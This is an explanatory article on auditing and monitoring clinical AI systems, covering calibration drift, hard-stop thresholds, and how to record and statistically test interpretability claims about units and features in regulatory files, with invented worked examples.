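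A product can pass every test and then get worse because the hospital buys a new scanner, the mix of patients changes or the manufacturer updates the model. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study of four clinical systems in use, in which calibration (the match between predicted risks and actual rates) deteriorated earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients by risk. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% and 40 of them develop the condition, it is poorly calibrated, even if it ranks higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones. A hospital that monitors only AUROC would not detect this error, because AUROC measures only ranking.

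Measuring errors is harder after release than before, because nobody routinely establishes the correct diagnosis for every patient. Liu and colleagues suggest using partial sources, such as adverse event reports and user feedback, and stating their limits. Clinicians' reactions to the software can also distort the measured error rate. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders may themselves make the patient meet a definition of sepsis, so that the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their study, although sepsis rates at their sites did not change after version 2 arrived.

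Monitoring also has to cover the software around the model. *State of the AI* describes a team that builds and deploys radiology tools for its own institution, where a router uses the information attached to each scan to select which tools process it. A routing error could send the wrong images to a good model. The team formed in 2019 but didn't begin monitoring in earnest until spring 2024.

Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the product. This minimum has to suit the number of cases in each check. Suppose the chest X-ray product has a true sensitivity of 86%, the hospital sees 28 pneumonias a month, and the hard stop is 80%. By chance alone, the product will miss six or more of the 28, and so fall below the hard stop, in about one month out of five. With 280 cases in each check, this would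 happen less than once in 100 checks. A small hospital could pool several months or share results with others, although it would then take longer to notice a real fault.

### Tested benefit without a known mechanism

If the software passes all these tests, a regulator might reasonably ask why anyone needs to know what unit 212 does. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often accepts treatments on this kind of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. London also argued that theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors, so demanding explanations could favour a plausible but less accurate system over a more accurate one.

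The history of heart medicine supports that warning. Doctors once gave patients certain drugs after a heart attack to suppress irregular heartbeats, which can be fatal. The drugs did suppress them, but also increased deaths in a large trial reported in 1989. Similarly, unit 212 might respond to consolidation and raise the pneumonia score as the manufacturer states, and the product might still harm patients, which only a test of outcomes would show.

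The usual reply is that tests cover only the conditions somebody tried. If a model makes no serious error in 300 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, and a rare combination of conditions may not occur in the test at all. Drug trials have the same limit, but Liu and colleagues point out that a drug has the same chemical structure for everyone who takes it, and the variation lies in how patients respond. An AI system, by contrast, is designed to react to small differences between inputs, and it can't use common sense to separate those caused by disease from those caused by a scanner.

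Knowledge of mechanism also helps doctors make predictions about patients the trial excluded. If the kidneys clear a drug, for example, a doctor can predict that a patient with kidney failure will need less of it. An internal reading of a network would be most valuable if it supported similar predictions about untested patients. So far it does so poorly, because a unit's effect can reverse in a new context. In the earlier sepsis example, a seizure changed the effect of raised lactate from +3 to −1. Ablation is itself a test on particular patients, so it can miss effects that occur only in patients outside its sample.

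London also holds that regulators should limit a system to the tasks for which it has been validated, a condition that manufacturers may find inconvenient. Validating the hip fracture detector in Adelaide would not have justified using it at Stanford with the same threshold.

DeGrave and colleagues give the strongest reason to go beyond ordinary validation. A shortcut that exists at every test site will not lower performance at any of them. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray as well at new hospitals as at the original ones, so either could be a shortcut that external validation would miss. They conclude that explanation should be required before clinical use. Their evidence supports a narrower requirement, because they confirmed the shortcuts by altering images, which requires no access to hidden units.

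Liu and colleagues think that running a model on new cases gives an auditor most of what full access would. That seems right for the faults described here, since researchers used outputs alone to find the low sensitivity at Stanford, the errors on abnormal bones and the late sepsis alerts. An auditor with only a list of its input variables could also have questioned version 1 of the Epic model, because it used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors give antibiotics once they suspect infection.

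Access to activations could still shorten the search for a cue that nobody suspects. In Ahsan and Wallace's study, for example, the race feature led them to test predictions of belligerence. Access could also help explain why the hip detector missed a displaced fracture. Heatmaps suggested that the network follows a curve along the inner edge of the hip, and that the broken pieces happened to form a similar curve, but the team could not confirm this from one case. With access to the units, they could look for those that respond to the curve, find other patients with fractures whose images activate the same units, and check whether the network misses those fractures too.

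## Writing an internal reading into an audit file

An analyst who reports that unit 212 responds to consolidation has made many choices, such as which images to use and what activation counts as firing. The manufacturer has to record these choices so that a reviewer can repeat the test, along with anything else the analyst tried, so that the reviewer can judge whether the finding was luck.

Research papers are a poor model for such a record. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers that explain networks by their internal workings. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims or ran a test designed to prove those assumptions wrong. The ten papers were chosen deliberately and coded by one person, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions and state what finding would count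 against them. For example, a manufacturer that writes that unit 212 drives the pneumonia score assumes that the drop after ablation comes from losing information about consolidation. An equally large drop after shifting random units would count against that assumption.

### What to record

The invented record below covers the label of unit 212. The manufacturer completes every row except the last two before running the test.

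| Entry | What the manufacturer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Consolidation is more common in X-rays on which unit 212 fires than in X-rays generally |
| Scope | Adults at hospitals A and B, standing and portable images |
| Version | Product 3.2, last convolutional layer, unit 212, with hashes of the weights and the image-processing code |
| Firing | Highest activation anywhere in the image is above 1.8 |
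| Data | 10,000 X-rays, one per patient, from patients whose images played no part in training or in choosing the label; radiologists label them without seeing activations |
| Test | Precision, with a 95% interval |
| Controls | 99 random directions in the same layer, set to fire equally often; random seed 41 |
| Withdraw the claim if | The interval extends below 15%, or any random direction does as well |
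| Result | 110 of the 400 images on which the unit fires show consolidation: 27.5%, interval 23% to 32%; best random direction 11% |
| Other attempts and failures | Searched 2,048 units and 14 labels on earlier images; planned test at hospital C not run |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes if anything in the file changes. Gigiu recommends linking evidence from explanations to hashes of the model or data, so a reviewer can confirm that the manufacturer tested the version it sells. The seed fixes the random choices, so another analyst can generate the same 99 directions. If unit 212 were no better than those directions, it would still come first about one time in 100.

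Consolidation appears in 5% of these X-rays, and the manufacturer has promised to withdraw the claim unless it appears in at least 15% of those that unit 212 picks out. Setting this threshold in advance matters because a claim that misses it "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form" (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, 2026). If the unit failed overall but did well in women over 60, the manufacturer could propose a new claim about those women, but that claim would need its own entry in the file and a test on new patients.

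*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is a good example of how to report the outcome. The researchers wrote decision rules for two sets of follow-up tests before running them, then added the results without editing the rules. In one verdict, they said a suspected flaw was present but they had not shown that it did harm. They also listed a planned check that they never ran.

Random directions are a fair control for a single unit, but a direction fitted to labelled images needs a stricter control. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models a hint naming a wrong answer, then studied whether their later explanations drew on internal information about the hint. In the strongest case, altering a direction fitted to the hint had a larger effect than altering a random direction for all three seeds. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled hint labels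 reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which hint the model had seen. A manufacturer that fits a "consolidation direction" should likewise shuffle the consolidation labels, fit the direction again and report both effects.

If a claim fails its test, Eftekharizadeh would record it as "not established". Consolidation may still affect the network's score through units or layers that nobody tested.

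### Chance findings among 3,072 features

Sainsbury and colleagues related each of 3,072 features from a health-record model to patients' survival. If none of the features had any connection with survival, testing each one at the 5% level would still produce about 154 false findings on average (0.05 × 3,072 = 153.6). A particular search could produce far more or far fewer, because features that tend to fire together also tend to pass or fail together. A manufacturer could pick the 20 most impressive findings, give them clinical labels and present them as persuasive evidence.

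The researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. A feature counts only if its p-value is below 0.05/3,072, or about 0.000016. This keeps the chance of even one false finding in the whole search to at most 5%. But real, weak associations will often miss such a strict threshold, especially for features that fire in few patients.

The correction for multiple testing must include every test the analyst ran, not just those reported in the file. Repeating the search at ten layers would produce about 1,536 chance findings. Trying several cut-offs for when a unit counts as firing, or several outcomes, would add more.

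A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to features that might help a small language model separate positive from negative film reviews. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the reviews. A classifier then receives both the real features and the copies. A copy can get more weight than its original only by chance, so the number of copies that do indicates how many real features probably got their weight by chance too.

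With a target rate of 10%, Enkhbayar kept 129 of the 512 most active features. The threshold allowed at most 11 copies to beat their originals by the margin a kept feature needed over its copy. The guarantee is approximate because the copies were built as if activations followed a bell curve, whereas most of a sparse autoencoder's activations are zero. Enkhbayar also treated the other 383 features as noise, although some may have real associations too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences.

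A list like this is useful for deciding what to investigate, but if a manufacturer cites one feature from it, a reviewer can't tell whether that feature is among the roughly 10% that are false.

### Testing the chosen feature on fresh patients

Even an honest analyst will overestimate the correlation between an outcome and a feature chosen because it looked best. Suppose that none of the 3,072 features is related to the outcome, and the analyst measures each correlation in 400 patients. Chance alone typically moves each correlation about 0.05 from zero, and the highest of 3,072 independent correlations will usually be about 0.18. If that feature were the only one tested, its p-value would be about 0.0004. In 400 new patients, its correlation would probably fall between −0.1 and 0.1.

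The bias also affects features with a real association, because the top result of a search usually scores high partly by chance. In the invented record, precision fell from 30% on the images used to choose the label to 27.5% on new ones. The file should report the 27.5% figure.

"Fresh" test data must come from different patients, not just different images, and those patients can be used only once. If the manufacturer sees a poor result, changes the label and tests again on the same patients, it has used them to choose the label. Eftekharizadeh therefore divided the data into one part for building the method, one for settling the remaining choices and one for a single final analysis.

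*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that many promising features fail a second test. The researchers selected 600 features from two small language models because each fired unusually often before a particular word. On separate text, they removed each feature and checked whether predictions of its word got worse by more than other predictions did. This happened for 45% of the 405 features they could test, compared with 0.5% of control features that fired about as often and as strongly. These word labels were therefore informative, but more than half of those tested had no support from this test.

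The test could also miss real effects, so the researchers measured how often by removing directions chosen for their influence on the word. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the features, so poor sensitivity explains few of the failures there. In the larger model, removing the directions often had the wrong effect, which makes a feature's failure harder to interpret. The test gave no result for another 191 of the 600 features because their words were too rare in the test text. Rare diseases will cause the same problem in clinical files, where the right entry for such a feature is "not tested".

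### Two proposals for reviewing this evidence

Reviewers have no accepted standard for judging such a record. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour. None meets all three criteria, and sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to develop standards. It begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour; a third later found that both were partly right. It calls for a public platform where researchers could criticise a claim, repeat an experiment or post a negative result at any time after publication. Experts would turn the practices that work into guidelines. Software would trace each claim to the experiments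 and assumptions behind it, and warn readers when one of those assumptions fails.

The proposal describes a hypothetical medical audit in which a model labels possible heart attacks "urgent" from short patient descriptions, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The auditors fix the model version, code, seeds and data, inspect the prompts, and reproduce the main results. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors instead measure the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non urgent", several of the components have no effect or the opposite effect, so the auditors reject the claim.

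For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" and "non urgent" logits of 1 each and an unrelated word a logit of 2. The probability of "urgent" is then 21%. If restoring a component changes only the unrelated word's logit, lowering it to 0, the probability of "urgent" doubles to 42%, although "urgent" is still no more likely than "non urgent". A classifier with two outputs can't have this problem, because its probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. The auditors didn't find the error when they reproduced the study because they repeated the same measurement, so a reviewer should ask for at least one measure that the manufacturer did not choose.

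Lan and colleagues say that nobody should rely on their system until people have tested and refined it, and that passing an audit wouldn't prove a claim correct. The platform depends on users they had not yet recruited. Outsiders also can't repeat experiments on medical products whose weights are confidential, though a notified body could still apply the guidelines during its own review.

Gigiu's November 2025 framework builds on two English standards for documenting clinical risk, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy health software. It adds evidence from explanations at five points.

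| Stage | Evidence to add | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Most influential variables overall, signs of bias | Hazard log |
| Validation | Explanations of single cases, effects of changing an input | Clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | Summary linking explanations to the remaining risks | Clinical safety case |
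| Monitoring after release | Changes in explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

Gigiu's worked example is a simulated sepsis model. SHAP scores suggest that the model relies too heavily on age and white cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The developers record in the hazard log that it may miss patients with unusual symptoms, then retrain it on augmented data. The new SHAP scores look more balanced, and explanations of individual cases agree with physiology. The developers include these scores and explanations in the safety case.

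The case has no performance figures, and nobody had tried the framework in a working NHS service. The hazard concerned missed patients, but the evidence that the developers had dealt with it consists mainly of further explanations. A real reviewer should not accept this without seeing the model's sensitivity in patients with unusual symptoms, before and after retraining. Gigiu's framework supports asking for these figures, because it treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and keeps performance and safety testing.

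The framework covers methods that relate outputs to inputs, but not readings of hidden units. A unit reading would fit best in the hazard log, as a reason to run a test. For example, if unit 212 lowers the pneumonia score in patients with pacemakers, the hazard is missed pneumonia in those patients, and the model's results for them will show whether it is real.

### When the product changes

Regulators may allow a manufacturer to retrain a product without a new review. After retraining, the old label for unit 212 is only a guess about the new version. If retraining started from new random weights, the new unit 212 has no connection to the old one. If it started from the old weights, the unit may have kept its role, but the manufacturer has to check.

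The quickest check is to rerun the recorded test on the new version with the same cut-off, controls and withdrawal rule. Suppose precision for unit 212 falls to 6%, while unit 77 now reaches 29%. The manufacturer can't just replace unit 212 with unit 77 in the file, because it found unit 77 by searching 2,048 units, and the new label needs its own test on fresh patients. Even if a unit keeps its label, its effect needs a new test, because later layers may now use the unit differently.

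When the network is updated, a manufacturer that reports features from a sparse autoencoder must also choose whether to keep the old autoencoder or train a new one. If it keeps the old one, it is applying directions learned from the old network to the new network's activations, and should report whether the reconstruction error has risen. If it trains a new one, the retraining alone may change the list of features, as Lim and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues found, so a new list doesn't show that the network itself has changed.

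Smaller changes require less checking. A new alert threshold does not change any activations, so the label remains valid, but the manufacturer must recount how many alerts the unit changes. New image-processing code can change activations even when the weights stay the same, so the record includes a hash of both the code and the weights. The same unit will also have lower precision at a hospital with fewer cases of consolidation.

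### An invented file with four claims

A reviewer can grade each claim by how far its internal evidence supports it. A claim is "usable alone" if the evidence supports its exact wording. It is "usable only with behaviour tests" if the evidence is sound but its importance for patients depends on the product's outputs. It is "not usable" if the evidence could easily look the same even if the claim were false.

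| Claim | Evidence offered | Missing check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation is more common when unit 212 fires | The completed record above | Children and other hospitals | Usable alone, within its scope |
| Unit 212 raises the pneumonia score | Removing it lowers the logit by 0.6 on average, more than any of 99 random units shifted equally | Effects by patient, and changed alerts | Usable only with behaviour tests |
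| The model does not use the type of X-ray as a shortcut | No unit among 2,048 responds mainly to portable images | Patients matched on type of X-ray; a planted shortcut | Not usable |
| The model is equally accurate in all ethnic groups | Unit 212 fires on 22% of consolidated lungs in white patients and 21% in Black patients | Sensitivity and specificity in each group | Not usable |

The first claim passes because it is modest. It would fail if the manufacturer wrote "detects consolidation", since the unit misses 390 of the 500 cases. A regulator learns little from the modest claim, which doesn't establish whether the unit affects the score.

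For the second claim, the reviewer asks for the effect in each of the 400 patients on whom the unit fired. It is +0.8 in 360 of them and −1.2 in the other 40, most of whom have pacemakers. The average of +0.6 was correct but did not show this reversal. So the reviewer runs the product on a larger group of patients with pacemakers to find out whether it misses their pneumonias. Sensitivity may still be normal in this group if other units make up for the reversal.

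The third claim fails because a model can use a shortcut without having a shortcut unit. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, added shortcuts to ordinary photographs, such as a faint digit in the corner that usually matched the class. They divided each network into six blocks and trained versions in which some blocks learned from photographs with the shortcut and others from photographs without it. No single block explained the whole increase in errors. Early blocks mostly encoded the shortcut, while later ones mostly lost the cues that would have worked without it. A search for units that encode the shortcut would miss this loss in the later blocks. The study compared blocks in non-clinical networks, so it doesn't show how widely a clinical shortcut would spread among units.

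A shortcut unit might also exist without anyone recognising it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images, although human experts could see no sign of it. An analyst would not know what to call such a unit from its top images. Finding a unit for portable images would not have proved that the network relied on this shortcut, because, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, a network can contain information about the scanner or hospital without relying on it.

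The manufacturer could make its search more informative by testing it on a model with a known shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues built such models for their study of unknown shortcuts, for example by adding a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They added the tag to other images and counted how often the prediction changed to pre-puberty. They judged a model to rely on the tag if this happened more than 85% of the time.

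If the manufacturer planted ten such shortcuts and its search found only two, finding none in the real product would be very weak evidence that it had none. Even finding all ten would be reassuring only about similar cues. The claim about portable images depends on the results from the matched patients, and if those are good, the manufacturer should cite them instead of the search.

The fourth claim is unsupported because equal activation does not imply equal accuracy. The pneumonia score depends on many other units, so unit 212 could behave identically in two groups while the product missed twice as many pneumonias in one. Reporting accuracy for each group instead helps only if the groups are large enough. Sainsbury and colleagues used SAE features to predict deaths in intensive care and obtained an AUROC of 0.864 for white patients, 0.911 for Black patients and 0.878 for Hispanic patients.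 The figures for Black and Hispanic patients are based on 28 and 10 deaths, so the researchers draw no strong conclusion about equity. A standard approximation gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 1 for Hispanic patients.

To support the word "equally", the manufacturer first has to state the largest difference in sensitivity it would still call equal. If it chooses 5 percentage points, and the product detects 86% of pneumonias in both groups, it would need about 370 patients with pneumonia in each group for the 95% confidence interval for the difference to stay within 5 points of zero.
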